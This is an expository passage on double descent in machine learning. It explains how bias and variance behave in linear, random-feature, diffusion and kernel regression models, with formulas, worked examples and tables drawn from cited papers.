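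Huang and colleagues derived a general rule that locates the peaks from which examples have zero variance along which directions. The rule uses a penalty that shrinks towards zero, instead of exact interpolation. They also observed two peaks after pooling real gene-expression measurements with synthetic samples from a generative model. If the examples share the same principal directions and all vary at least somewhat along each of them, the only peak is the classical one at p = n, however much the amounts of variation differ. Image classifiers routinely train on augmented data, so a second peak in a network's error curve isn't by itself evidence of something peculiar to deep learning.

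### What a linear model leaves out

Hastie and colleagues argue for applying these results to networks in two steps. First, if a network is so wide that training barely moves its weights, its output is approximately linear in the changes to those weights. The features are then the derivatives of the output with respect to each weight at the random starting point, and gradient descent finds the minimum-norm fit. Second, they assume that such features behave like Gaussian ones with the same covariance. They verified this for one class of nonlinear random features, whose limits match the isotropic formulas exactly, and the theory of random-feature models extends this result much further.

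The approximation fails for a network whose weights move substantially, because its features change during training, while the linear theory treats them as fixed. ICLR Blogposts describe the overparametrized linear fit as a kind of representation learning, since it replaces each test input with its projection onto the span of the training inputs. But the training outputs don't affect that projection. A network can use the outputs to learn which directions matter, which would alter both the bias and the effective noise in the formulas above. The weak-features model shows how large the effect could be, since putting the useful features first was enough to lower the best excess risk from 0.63 to 0.08.

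Adding a feature to a linear model adds a parameter and also gives the model a new measurement of each input, whereas widening a neural network adds parameters without changing the inputs. *Triple descent and the two kinds of overfitting* (2020) treats the resulting error peaks as inherently different, with the error of linear regression peaking when the number of examples equals the input dimension, and that of a neural network when it is comparable to the number of parameters. Experiments on ordinary linear regression can't show which of these two numbers matters, because there they are the same.

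## Exact results for random-feature models

Unlike linear regression on raw inputs, a random-feature model can be widened without changing the inputs, the true function or the training set. For these models, theorists have proved that bias falls steadily with width if it is defined as the error of the average prediction over every source of randomness. Variance peaks at the interpolation threshold, but it can have more than one peak.

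### A network with a frozen first layer

As in the random-feature experiments of Belkin and colleagues, the first layer of a two-layer network stays at its random initial values. It turns an input x into p features,

g(w₁·x/√d), …, g(w_p·x/√d),

where each w is a vector of d random weights and g is a fixed function called the activation, such as the ReLU, g(z) = max(0, z). Training fits only the p output coefficients, usually by ridge regression, so exact fitting becomes possible at p = n.

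Unlike the random-feature model, ordinary networks train their first layer too. The model describes them best in the "lazy" regime from the previous section, where training barely moves the weights. *Double Trouble in Double Descent* (d'Ascoli, Refinetti and colleagues, 2020) points out that redrawing the random features in this regime amounts to restarting training from new initial weights.

The exact theory lets n, d and p grow together at fixed ratios. In this limit the risk no longer varies from one draw to the next. It depends only on the ratios, the noise level, the penalty and the activation. Mei and Montanari (2019), in *The generalization error of random features regression*, proved that the features can be replaced by simpler Gaussian ones without changing the limiting risk. Apart from a constant, each feature behaves like a noisy linear measurement of the input:

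g(w·x/√d) ≈ μ₁(w·x)/√d + μ⋆ · (independent noise).

For an activation function g and a standard normal variable z, μ₁ is the mean of z·g(z), and μ⋆² is the variance of g(z) minus μ₁². The ratio c = μ⋆²/μ₁² measures how nonlinear the activation is. It is 0 for a linear function, about 0.07 for tanh and about 0.36 for the ReLU.

This equivalence also shows a weakness of the theory. When n and p are only proportional to d, the model can learn just the linear part of the true function, and the rest acts as extra label noise. In Mei and Montanari's simulations with 300 examples in 100 dimensions, a linear function with noisy labels gave almost the same test error as two noise-free functions whose nonlinear parts had the same variance as that noise.

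### The risk curve

Mei and Montanari give the limiting risk as a ratio of long polynomials. When the ridge penalty shrinks to zero, their formula reduces to something much shorter. Let q be the positive solution of

q · min(n, p)/d = (1 − q)(c + q).

When p < n, q is the share of the signal that even the best weighted sum of the p features would miss with unlimited data. It falls as features are added. When p > n, it stays at the value it reached at p = n. With v = (d/n)(1 − q)², the excess risk is

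r²q · n/(n − p) + σ² · p/(n − p) for p < n,
(r²q² + σ²v)/(1 − v) + (r²q + σ²) · n/(p − n) for p > n.

Below the threshold, extra features reduce q, but they also make the factor n/(n − p) grow without limit as p approaches n. Past the threshold, only the last term depends on the width, so the risk always falls as p grows toward infinity.

Mei and Montanari plot a case with ReLU features, n = 3d, r² = 1 and no label noise. The formula gives an excess risk of about 0.62 at p = n/2, which is near the lowest point left of the peak. The risk is 1.6 at p = 0.9n, 0.17 at p = 2n and 0.03 in the infinite-width limit, where it is lowest. The full double descent curve therefore appears without label noise or features withheld from the model. The simulated errors agreed closely with the theory.

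With the training inputs and random weights held fixed, the σ² terms in the formulas are the variance and the r² terms are the bias. Both contain a factor that diverges at p = n. Mei and Montanari proved that both also fall steadily beyond that point, whereas the bias in isotropic linear regression rises there. Under this decomposition, the whole peak is bias when there is no noise.

Their proof takes the limit of large dimensions before shrinking the penalty to zero. They conjecture that the reverse order, which describes the exact minimum-norm interpolator, gives the same result.

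Tuning the penalty for each width removes the peak, as it does for random projections in linear regression. But a very wide model may need no penalty, because the independent noise in the features adds a constant to the similarity of each training input with itself, which acts as a ridge penalty. Mei and Montanari call this self-induced regularization. They found a critical SNR above which any further penalty hurts, and their formula for it simplifies to 1/c, or about 2.75 for the ReLU. This agrees with the best penalty for linear regression from the previous section. In terms of the d inputs, that penalty is dσ²/r² and the built-in one is cd, which is already large enough when c exceeds 1/SNR.

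### Splitting variance between weights and data

A diverging bias is hard to interpret as a limit on what the model can represent, since wider models can represent more. In *Understanding Double Descent Requires a Fine-Grained Bias-Variance Decomposition*, Adlam and Pennington (2020) instead count every random ingredient as a source of variance and divide the variance among the sources.

Start with two sources, the initial weights W and the training data D. At one test input, write the prediction as

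f̂ = f̄ + A(W) + A(D) + A(W, D).

Here f̄ is the average over both weights and data. A(W) is the average over data for given weights, minus f̄, and A(D) is the average over weights for given data, minus f̄. The interaction A(W, D) is the remainder. By construction, it averages to zero over weights for any fixed data, and over data for any fixed weights. The cross-products vanish for the same reason, so the total variance is V_W + V_D + V_WD.

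This invented example has two possible sets of weights and two possible training sets, all equally likely. The entries are predictions.

| | Data 1 | Data 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights 1 | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| Weights 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Average | 6 | 4 | 5 |

The four predictions have a variance of 6. The row averages, 6 and 4, have a variance of 1, so V_W = 1. The column averages are also 6 and 4, so V_D = 1. The remaining 4 is the interaction between the weights and the training set. The prediction of 9 requires both the first set of weights and the first training set, since replacing either one with its alternative gives 3.

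The usual way to split the variance depends on the order of averaging. Computing the variance across weights first, separately for each training set, gives 9 and 1. Their average, 5, is assigned to the weights, which leaves 1 for the data. Reversing the order gives 5 to the data and 1 to the weights, because the interaction is assigned to whichever source comes first. Adlam and Pennington proved that their split is the only one that treats all sources alike and in which the variance explained by any group of sources is the sum of the parts involving only that group. Statisticians call this method analysis of variance.

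### The source of the peak

Adlam and Pennington then split the data into the inputs X and the label noise ε, which gives seven possible parts, and derived the limit of each for random-feature regression. The parts for noise alone and for noise combined only with weights vanish because noise affects predictions through the particular inputs it is attached to, so averaging over the inputs cancels the independent noise values.

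They proved that as the penalty goes to zero, the bias equals r²q², which falls with width until p = n and stays constant afterwards. They also proved that exactly two parts of the variance diverge at the threshold: the interaction of inputs with weights, and the three-way interaction of inputs, noise and weights.

The table gives the parts for ReLU features (shifted to have mean zero), with n = 3d, r² = 1 and σ² = 0.1. "Data alone" combines the part from the inputs with the part from inputs and noise together.

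| p/n | Bias | Weights alone | Data alone | Inputs × weights | Inputs × noise × weights | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.89 |
| 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.08 | 0.72 |
| 0.9 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 1.46 | 0.87 | 2.53 |
| 1.1 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 1.34 | 1.00 | 2.51 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
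| 10 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

Near the threshold, the two interactions make up more than nine tenths of the risk. As in linear regression, small singular values cause the peak, but here they belong to the feature matrix, which depends on both the inputs and the weights. If a training set gives a nearly singular matrix with one set of weights, changing the weights usually moves the small singular value to a different direction or removes it.

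Label noise raises the peak but is not necessary for it. In the risk formula, the diverging factor multiplies r²q + σ², so the signal that the features do not capture acts as extra noise, as omitted features do in linear regression. In the table's example, r²q is 0.145 at the threshold, compared with a noise variance of 0.1. The noise-free peak disappears only if the features capture the whole signal, for example when the activation is linear and n is at least d.

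### Averaging in a different order

d'Ascoli and colleagues had split the same variance a few months earlier, in a fixed order. They first measured the scatter from label noise, then the scatter from the initial weights after averaging over the noise, and finally the scatter from the training inputs after averaging over both. They found that the noise and initialization variances diverge at p = n and then decay, while the sampling variance and the bias have a kink at the threshold and stay constant beyond it. They concluded that double descent originates in noise and initialization.

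At p = 1.1n in the table's example, the order used by d'Ascoli and colleagues gives 1.03 for noise, 1.45 for the weights and 0.007 for the inputs. Taking the inputs before the weights does not change the noise term, but it gives 1.35 for the inputs and 0.11 for the weights. Their calculation is correct, and Adlam and Pennington recover it as a special case of their formulas. But the conclusion that initialization rather than sampling causes the peak depends on the chosen order.

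The order-dependent quantities are still useful in practice. Retraining on the same data from new random weights produces the weights' own variance plus both interactions, which at p = 1.1n is 2.45 of a total variance of 2.49. Keeping the weights and collecting new data produces 2.38. Near the threshold, redrawing either source produces almost all the variance, so an experiment that redraws only one of them cannot show which is responsible.

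d'Ascoli and colleagues also explain why Mei and Montanari found a diverging bias. With the weights and inputs fixed, their bias includes the initialization and sampling variances. The replica method that d'Ascoli and colleagues used, a technique from statistical physics, is not rigorous, but their predictions matched simulations with d = 200.

### Why averaging models removes the peak

Suppose one trains k_W networks from independent initial weights on each of k_D independent training sets and averages all the predictions. Adlam and Pennington show that the bias stays the same and the variance becomes

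V_W/k_W + V_D/k_D + V_WD/(k_W k_D).

The interaction has mean zero over the weights for fixed data and over the data for fixed weights, so averaging over either one shrinks it. Since the interaction contains everything that diverges, averaging over many sets of weights (ensembling) or many training sets (bagging) removes the peak. The formula describes an idealized form of bagging in which each model gets fresh data, whereas in practice bagging resamples a single training set.

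When the total number of models is fixed, the interaction shrinks by the same factor for every choice of k_D and k_W, so the best ratio k_D/k_W depends only on the other two parts and equals V_D/V_W. In the table's example, this ratio is about 0.14 at p = n/3, which favors more sets of weights, and about 4 at p = 10n, which favors more training sets.

For an ensemble of K networks trained on the same training set with p > n, the width-dependent part of the excess risk is (r²q + σ²) · n/(K(p − n)). d'Ascoli and colleagues had derived this 1/K factor and found that an infinite ensemble of networks of any width past the threshold does as well as a single infinitely wide network, so the ensemble's error does not depend on width past the threshold. They saw the same flattening in five-layer networks trained close to the lazy regime.

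Past the threshold, one network K times as wide has lower risk than an average of K networks, because Kp − n is larger than K(p − n). At p = 1.1n in the example, averaging two networks lowers the excess risk from 2.51 to 1.28, while doubling the width lowers it to 0.26. But doubling the width of a network with p = n/2 puts it exactly at the peak, whereas averaging two such networks lowers the risk from 0.72 to 0.43. Ensembling also takes less compute, since fitting p features requires inverting a p × p matrix.

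Below the threshold, even an infinite ensemble does worse than a very wide network. At p = n/2 its error is 0.13, compared with 0.06 for a network of infinite width. d'Ascoli and colleagues attribute this to an implicit ridge penalty that grows as the individual networks get narrower. Past the threshold, averaging works best when each network is under-regularized. In their comparison at n = d and an SNR of 100, an infinite ensemble with almost no penalty beat a single network with the best penalty.

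### A variance hump away from the threshold

Yang and colleagues backed their hypothesis of falling bias and unimodal variance with a theorem about an even simpler network. Its activation is linear, the first layer is random, the labels have no noise, and training fits the second layer with a ridge penalty. The number of examples grows faster than the input dimension, so n/d goes to infinity while p/d stays fixed. If the penalty is tiny and the signal has unit strength,

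bias = (1 − p/d)², variance = (p/d)(1 − p/d) for p ≤ d,

and both are essentially zero for larger p. The bias falls steadily, and the variance rises to a maximum of 1/4 at p = d/2 and then falls.

The result holds because the network can only learn coefficient vectors in the p-dimensional space spanned by its first-layer weights. With unlimited data it learns the projection of the true vector onto that space, and the total risk is the share of the squared length that the projection misses, which is 1 − p/d on average. Averaging over random weights turns the projection into multiplication by p/d, so the average prediction misses a fraction 1 − p/d of the signal, and the bias is the square of that fraction. The variance is the risk minus the bias. The sample-size formulas of the previous section have the same form, but there the training inputs, rather than the weights, determine the random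 subspace.

This variance peak is separate from the interpolation peak, because n/d goes to infinity and the point p = n therefore lies infinitely far to the right. The network reaches zero training error at p = d, because the labels are noise-free and it can then represent the true function, but its variance there is zero. The risk falls linearly as 1 − p/d, with no peak. The theorem shows that variance can be unimodal while the test error falls steadily, but it does not explain the peak in double descent. Yang and colleagues also plotted cases with n/d between 0.15 and 1.5, in which the bias still fell and the variance still had one peak.

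Their formula gives little support to their conjecture that the ridge penalty brings the variance down in wide models, because the hump in the variance remains as the penalty goes to zero. A small penalty moves the maximum slightly to the left, to p = d/2 − λ₀d, where λ₀ is d/n times the penalty coefficient used with the summed squared error.

In Adlam and Pennington's terms, the hump is the part of the variance that comes from the weights alone. One model can have both the hump and the interpolation peak. Adlam and Pennington's main example has tanh features, n = 16d and an SNR of 100. For r² = 1, their formulas give a total variance of about 0.26 at p = d/2, 0.03 at p = 4d and 0.23 at p = 15d, and an infinite variance at p = 16d. So the variance has two peaks, even though the bias never increases. The test error peaks only at the threshold, because the bias falls faster than the variance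 rises as p increases toward the hump. With fewer examples per dimension or more noise, as in the table above, the two variance peaks merge.

Adlam and Pennington found another departure when they extended the theory to lazy training of both layers. A network of width p then has p(d + 1) adjustable weights, so even a very narrow one can fit the data exactly. Yet three parts of the variance had finite peaks slightly before p = n, far beyond the interpolation threshold.

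### Training by stochastic gradient descent

These formulas assume that training finds the exact ridge or minimum-norm solution. Liu, Suykens and Cevher (2021), in *On the Double Descent of Random Features Models Trained with SGD*, analysed stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the coefficients after each example. They considered a single pass through the data and took the average of all the iterates as the final model. The step size is constant or shrinks as t^(−a), where t is the step number and 0 ≤ a < 1. Their data need not be Gaussian, and their bounds hold at finite sizes. Up to constants, they proved

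bias ≤ n^(a−1),
variance ≤ σ² · p · n^(a−1) for p ≤ n,
variance ≤ σ² · (1 + n^(a−1) + n/p) for p > n.

The variance bound rises with width up to p = n and then falls to a constant, while the bias bound does not depend on the width. Liu and colleagues interpret this as monotone bias and unimodal variance.

Upper bounds are weaker evidence than exact formulas, because the true curve can have any shape below the bound. With a constant step size, the variance bound never diverges, and it falls only from about 2σ² just past the threshold to σ², a difference that the unspecified constants could hide. With shrinking steps, the two halves of the bound don't meet at p = n, where the left half gives σ²n^a and the right half about 2σ², so part of the apparent peak comes from the proof.

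The bias bound of Liu and colleagues is consistent with the diverging bias that Mei and Montanari find, even though both average only over label noise. Liu and colleagues measure error relative to the best function that the features can represent, which leaves out the rest of the signal, the source of the peak that appears even without label noise. They also stop after one pass over the data, which limits how far training can fit directions in which the features barely vary, much as a ridge penalty would.

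They tested the theory on 600 MNIST images of the digits 3 and 7. Both SGD and the minimum-norm solution showed double descent, with SGD slightly worse. Because they made only one pass, they started SGD near the minimum-norm solution, with noise added, so some of the peak in the SGD curve may come from that starting point. They had to assume a noise level for the labels to compute the bias and variance terms.

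### When the bias rises again

In all of these models, each training example supplies one equation to fit. A diffusion model is trained on each image many times with different noise, so each image supplies many equations. *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models* (September 2026) analyzes a random-feature model trained on n examples with m fixed noise draws each. It defines bias using an average over both training sets and initial weights, as Adlam and Pennington do.

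The target is the score, which gives the direction in which the probability density of noisy images rises fastest. The output has d components, so an exact fit must match nmd numbers with pd coefficients, which puts the interpolation threshold at p = nm. The test loss reaches its minimum and begins to rise much earlier, at p around n, for any m. Between p ≈ n and p = nm, it depends only on p/n. Past the peak, the variance falls, as in regression, but the bias keeps growing, and both level off at high values. The test loss therefore falls again but stays above its earlier minimum.

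The bias rises because, as m grows, the training loss approaches one whose minimizer is the score of the training images blurred by noise. A model that reaches this minimizer has memorized its training set, and it removes any difference between a new image and the nearest training image as if it were noise. This error occurs with every training set, so averaging over training sets does not cancel it, and it counts as bias. Larger models come closer to the memorizing solution.

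With m = 1 the problem is ordinary regression, and the loss past the peak drops below its earlier minimum. This behavior already changes visibly at m = 2. When m is infinite, the interpolation peak disappears and the loss has a single minimum, at a moderate model size. Standard image models see each training image about 2,000 times, so they would have to be enormous to reach the interpolation threshold. The paper places them on the rising part of the loss curve before that threshold.

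The experiments used U-Nets, the convolutional networks common in diffusion models, with 29,000 to 240 million parameters, trained on small grayscale face photographs. With n = 2,048 images and m = 8 noise draws per image, the test loss fell, rose to a peak, and fell again as the networks grew, levelling off above its first minimum. The peak occurred roughly where the parameter count equalled nmd, the number of values to be fitted, which was about 17 million. It moved to larger networks as n or m increased. In networks trained on separate sets of images, the bias rose before the peak and the variance fell after it.

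The U-Net bias also had its own peak, which the random-feature theory does not predict. Because the true score of real photographs is unknown, the measured bias includes a constant that does not depend on model size. The evidence comes from one dataset and networks much smaller than leading image models.

Regularization removes the peak in test loss in both settings. The random-feature test loss falls steadily as p grows when the ridge penalty is tuned for each width, and the U-Net test loss does the same when training stops at the best time. Large regularized models do better than unregularized models of any size.

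## Kernel regression: how the variance depends on sample size

A random-feature model becomes kernel regression as the number of features goes to infinity. The error is then plotted against the sample size n, relative to the input dimension d. In most of the results below, the bias falls as n grows. The variance can have one peak, several or none, depending on the kernel, the penalty and how unevenly the inputs vary.

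### A model with no size to vary

A kernel k(x, x′) is a function that scores the similarity of two inputs. The Gaussian kernel, for example, is exp(−‖x − x′‖²/(2w²)), where w sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. Kernel ridge regression chooses the function f that minimizes

(1/n) Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² + λ‖f‖²,

where the norm ‖f‖ depends on the kernel and is large for functions that the kernel treats as rough. The solution has a closed form,

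f̂(x) = k(x, X)(K + nλI)⁻¹y.

Here K is the n × n table of similarities among the training inputs, k(x, X) is the row of similarities between the new input x and the training inputs, and I is the identity matrix. With λ = 0, f̂ is the minimum-norm interpolator.

Every kernel corresponds to linear regression on a fixed list of features. For inputs that are single numbers, the kernel (1 + xx′)² equals 1 + 2xx′ + x²x′², so it corresponds to regression on 1, √2·x and x². The Gaussian kernel has an infinite list of features and can fit any number of distinct training inputs exactly. It has no interpolation threshold, so a peak in its variance must have another cause.

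The features come in groups, however. A typical kernel built from the inner product x·x′ contains d features that are linear in the inputs, about d²/2 that multiply two inputs, about d³/6 that multiply three, and so on. Since n examples can determine at most n coefficients, what the model learns depends on where n falls in the sequence d, d²/2, d³/6, so the natural axis is n relative to d.

Kernel results also cover extremely wide networks in the lazy regime, whose predictions match ridgeless regression with a particular kernel, the neural tangent kernel.

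### A ridge penalty that comes with the kernel

In 2018 Belkin, Ma and Mandal drew attention to kernel predictors that fit their training data exactly and still predict well. In *Just Interpolate*, Liang and Rakhlin (2018) gave an explanation for high-dimensional inputs. They considered kernels of the form h(x·x′/d), where h is smooth and nonlinear and the sample size n is similar to the input dimension d.

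Suppose h(t) = eᵗ, d = 500 and the inputs have independent standard normal coordinates. For two different training inputs, x·x′/d is typically about 0.045 in size, because it averages 500 products with random signs. In that range eᵗ is close to its tangent 1 + t, and at t = 0.045 they differ by only 0.001. For an input paired with itself, x·x/d is close to 1, where eᵗ is 2.72 and the tangent is 2. The table K is therefore approximately the table for the linear kernel 1 + t, with an extra 0.72 in every diagonal entry.

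In general, if τ is the average variance of an input coordinate,

K ≈ h(0) · (a table of ones) + h′(0) · XXᵀ/d + c₀I, with c₀ = h(τ) − h(0) − τh′(0).

A ridge penalty also adds a constant, nλ, to the diagonal of K. An interpolating kernel predictor is therefore close to a linear ridge predictor with penalty c₀, even though its own λ is zero. The linear kernel has no curvature, so its c₀ is zero. Mei and Montanari's self-induced regularization in random-feature models is the same effect.

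Liang and Rakhlin's bound on the variance is, up to a constant factor and a remainder that vanishes in high dimension,

(σ²/d) Σ tᵢ/(b + tᵢ)².

The tᵢ are the eigenvalues of XXᵀ/d (the squared singular values of X divided by d), and b = c₀/h′(0). A tiny eigenvalue contributes about 1/tᵢ when b = 0, but a positive b limits each term to at most 1/(4b).

For isotropic inputs, this expression is exactly the variance of linear ridge regression with penalty L = bd. The standard large-size formula for ridge regression then gives these values, in units of σ²:

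| n/d | b = 0 (linear kernel) | b = 0.01 | b = 0.1 | b = 0.72 (h(t) = eᵗ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.15 |
| 1 | infinite | 4.5 | 1.14 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.17 |

The variance has a single peak in every column. The formula's maximum over n is at n = (1 + b)d, where the variance is σ²/(2b + 2√(b(1 + b))). The exponential kernel's variance therefore peaks at only 0.27σ², near n = 1.7d, whereas the linear kernel's variance diverges at n = d.

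The built-in penalty also depends on the data, and it adds bias. Liang and Rakhlin evaluated their bounds for 500 examples in 100 dimensions. When a few directions carried most of the input variance, the built-in penalty was 0.005, the variance bound was 14.3 and the bias bound was 0.08. When the variance was spread more evenly, the penalty was 0.75, the variance bound was 0.19 and the bias bound was 1.6. Interpolation works best between these extremes.

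They also tested interpolation on MNIST, training a Gaussian kernel predictor on roughly 10,000 images for each of the 45 pairs of digits. Test error was lower with no penalty (λ = 0) than with λ = 0.1 or λ = 1 on all 45 pairs, and lower than with any of eight positive penalties on a finer grid on all but one pair. The experiment measured only total test error. MNIST labels contain few mistakes, so there was little label noise for an explicit penalty to suppress.

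### Adding an explicit penalty

*Kernel regression in high dimensions* (Liu, Liao and Suykens, 2021) extends this analysis to positive ridge penalties, using the fixed-design decomposition.

To bound the bias, they compare the noise-averaged prediction with the ridge solution that unlimited data would give. One part of the bias comes from having only n inputs, and the other from the penalty itself. If the true function belongs to the kernel's function class and the penalty shrinks as λ = Cn^(−s), with s between 0 and 1/2, then up to constants

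bias ≤ n^(−s).

For smoother true functions the bound becomes n^(−2sr), where r, at most 1, measures smoothness relative to the kernel. Neither bound depends on d. Much of the fall comes from the shrinking penalty, since the bound does not fall at s = 0, where the penalty stays constant. A separate bound for λ = 0 falls as 1/√n.

The main term of the variance bound has the same form as before,

(σ²h′(0)/d) Σ tᵢ/(b + tᵢ)², now with b = nλ + c₀,

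where the tᵢ are the eigenvalues of the linear part of K. The explicit and built-in penalties simply add up. A single term in the sum grows with tᵢ until tᵢ = b and shrinks afterwards. While n is below d, each new example adds an eigenvalue and enlarges the existing ones, so the sum tends to grow. Once n passes d, the number of eigenvalues stops growing, the existing ones increase in proportion to n, and the variance falls towards zero.

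Whether a penalty moves the peak left or right depends on how the penalty changes with n. For isotropic inputs and a constant b, the peak is at n = (1 + b)d, to the right of d. A constant λ instead makes nλ grow in proportion to n. If b = a·n/d for some constant a, the same formula puts the peak at n = d/(1 + a), to the left of d, with the same height as for a constant b = a. For example, the peak is at 0.91d with a = 0.1 and at 1.1d with b = 0.1, and its height is 1.16σ² in both cases. Liu and colleagues study penalties whose nλ grows with n, so in their results a stronger penalty moves the peak to smaller n. If the penalty is strong enough, the variance bound falls from the start.

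Depending on which bound dominates, their sum can take any of the three shapes from the invented table in the first section.

As with the SGD bounds, however, the true variance can follow a different curve from its bound. Suppose the eigenvalues are tᵢ = n/i, one of the cases in the paper, with c₀ = 0.5 and λ = 0.01. Liu and colleagues bound the sum Σ tᵢ/(b + tᵢ)² by a multiple of n/b², which has a single peak at n = 50 and has halved by n = 300. Over the same range, the sum itself rises from about 10 to about 18, and its single peak is near n = 300.

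In Liu and colleagues' synthetic test, the inputs had d = 500 dimensions with harmonically decaying variances, the true function was sin(‖x‖²), and the label noise had unit variance. Over 10 trials, the bias fell steadily and the variance had a single peak, which moved to smaller n as the penalty grew. The variance was the larger term, so the risk was bell-shaped. The theoretical variance term followed the shape of the true variance. They replaced each kernel with its linear approximation and set c₀ to zero, so the test checks only the effect of the explicit penalty and cannot show peaks that nonlinear features might cause.

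On real data, Liu and colleagues used unpenalized kernels. With 1,000 examples from YearPredictionMSD, a dataset for predicting a song's release year from 90 audio measurements, the test error rose and then fell as n grew. On MNIST it fell steadily. They suggest that the built-in penalty may explain the MNIST result, though c₀ was only on the order of 0.001 there. They did not measure bias and variance separately in either experiment.

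### One peak for each polynomial degree

The linear approximation of K holds while n is comparable to d. With many more examples, the model starts to learn quadratic features, and the variance can rise again. Xiao, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Precise Learning Curves and Higher-Order Scaling Limits for Dot Product Kernel Regression*, derived exact formulas for inputs spread uniformly over a sphere. They found a variance peak near

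n ≈ dᵏ/k! for every whole number k.

For d = 100, the peaks are near 100, 5,000 and 167,000 examples.

There are about dᵏ/k! independent functions of degree k on the sphere. When n is close to that number, the data far outnumber the functions of lower degree, so the model has already learned them. The functions of higher degree far outnumber the data, and they add an almost constant term to the diagonal of K, which acts as a penalty. This leaves a regression with about dᵏ/k! unknown coefficients and n examples. Xiao and colleagues proved that its eigenvalues follow the same distribution as those in linear regression, so small eigenvalues appear when n is about dᵏ/k!.

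Their formulas therefore reduce to the ridge formula above, applied once per degree. Write hₖ for the weight that the kernel gives to degree k, and Fₖ² for the mean square of the degree-k part of the true function. Near the k-th peak, the relative penalty is

bₖ = (nλ + hₖ₊₁ + hₖ₊₂ + …)/hₖ.

The variance is the tabulated value for that penalty, with dᵏ/k! in place of d and with σ² replaced by

σ² + Fₖ₊₁² + Fₖ₊₂² + ….

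The bias falls in steps, losing the degree-k part of the true function as n passes the k-th peak.

Xiao and colleagues compared the formulas with simulations in 24 dimensions, with up to 24,000 examples, no label noise and no penalty. With a kernel whose weights fell by a factor of 32 from one degree to the next, the error had several peaks, and the theory matched them closely even though the dimension was low. In such a low dimension, counting all functions up to degree k is more accurate, and it puts the first three peaks near 24, 320 and 2,900 examples. The theory assumes that the higher-degree coefficients of the true function are random, but it also matched the simulated error for single draws of the function.

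Liang, Rakhlin and Zhai (2019), in *On the Multiple Descent of Minimum-Norm Interpolants*, had already found signs of this pattern. For n between dᵏ and dᵏ⁺¹, they proved that the fixed-design variance of the interpolator is at most

C(dᵏ/n + n/dᵏ⁺¹),

where C does not depend on n or d. The dᵏ/n part is the cost of estimating about dᵏ coefficients from n noisy examples. The n/dᵏ⁺¹ part comes from the noise that the interpolator has to absorb with its higher-degree features, and it is small when those features are plentiful. Leaving out C, for d = 100 the bound is 0.2 at n = 1,000, about 1 at n = 10,000 and 0.2 again at n = 100,000.

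This is again only an upper bound, and Liang and colleagues left open whether a matching lower bound exists. As evidence that the peaks are real, they fixed n = 5,000, varied d, and found variance peaks at the predicted dimensions. Xiao and colleagues later used exact formulas to confirm the peaks for inputs on a sphere. The upper bound ignores constants, so it misses the factor 1/k! in the peaks' locations.

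The bound also implies that if the kernel is a polynomial of degree k, the variance is at most a multiple of dᵏ/n once n is well above dᵏ, because the kernel has no higher-degree features. Such a kernel therefore has no peaks after the k-th. For kernels with features of every degree, the valleys between peaks become shallower as k grows. At the bottom of the valley after dᵏ, the bound shrinks with sample size only as n^(−1/(2k+1)), which is n^(−1/3) for the first valley and n^(−1/5) for the second. This fits an earlier result by Rakhlin and Zhai for the Laplace kernel, which resembles the Gaussian kernel but has a kink where x = x′. They showed that when d stays fixed, the error of its interpolator does not go to zero however large n gets.

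### Unlearned signal as noise

In the variance formula of Xiao and colleagues, the parts of the true function that the model has not yet learned are added to the label noise. Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2020) derived this effect for general kernels and input distributions in *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression*, using the random-design decomposition.

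Any kernel has a set of eigenfunctions, which are uncorrelated functions of the input, each with a weight ηᵢ. Split the true function into these components. Averaged over training sets, the predictor recovers component i multiplied by

nηᵢ/(nηᵢ + κ),

where κ > 0 solves κ = L + Σ κηᵢ/(κ + nηᵢ), and L = nλ is the penalty on the summed squared error. For a fixed L, every one of these factors rises towards 1 as n grows, so the bias falls steadily whatever the kernel and the data. Components with large weights are learned first. Like d'Ascoli and colleagues, they relied on the non-rigorous replica method.

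Parts of the true function that the model has not learned act as noise for the same reason that omitted features do in linear regression. When n is close to d, the model has far too few examples to estimate the d²/2 quadratic coefficients, so the quadratic part of the true function acts as noise for the linear fit. The quadratic part stops acting as noise once n is well above d²/2, because the model has then learned it. Any part of the true function that the kernel cannot express acts as noise at every sample size.

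A variance peak does not always produce a peak in the error, because the bias is falling at the same time. Canatar and colleagues worked out when the error peaks at each degree. Let b be the relative penalty, as above, and let the relative noise be the label noise plus the unlearned signal, divided by the signal that the model is currently learning. The error peaks only if the relative noise exceeds a threshold that grows with b and equals 2b + 1 when b is at least 1.

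This condition explains a result from Xiao and colleagues. They simulated four convolutional kernels whose weights fall by a constant ratio from each degree to the next. The true function had Fₖ² = 1/k² up to degree 7, so without label noise the relative noise at the first peak is 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/49 ≈ 0.51. The table shows the results of applying Canatar and colleagues' threshold formula to the four kernels.

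| Ratio between successive weights | Relative penalty b | Relative noise needed for an error peak | Error in the simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.98 | 2.97 | Falls steadily |
| 8 | 0.14 | 0.76 | Falls steadily |
| 32 | 0.032 | 0.22 | Several peaks |
| 128 | 0.008 | 0.06 | Several peaks |

The relative noise of 0.51 exceeds the threshold only for the last two kernels, the ones whose error had peaks. The variance formula has a peak for each degree in all four cases. For the first two kernels, the falling bias hides those peaks, so the learning curve can be smooth even though the variance rises and falls repeatedly.

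As in linear regression, one penalty is best at every sample size within a stage, and it removes the peak. Canatar and colleagues showed that this penalty makes b equal to the relative noise. Because both change from one degree to the next, a fixed penalty will usually be best for only one stage.

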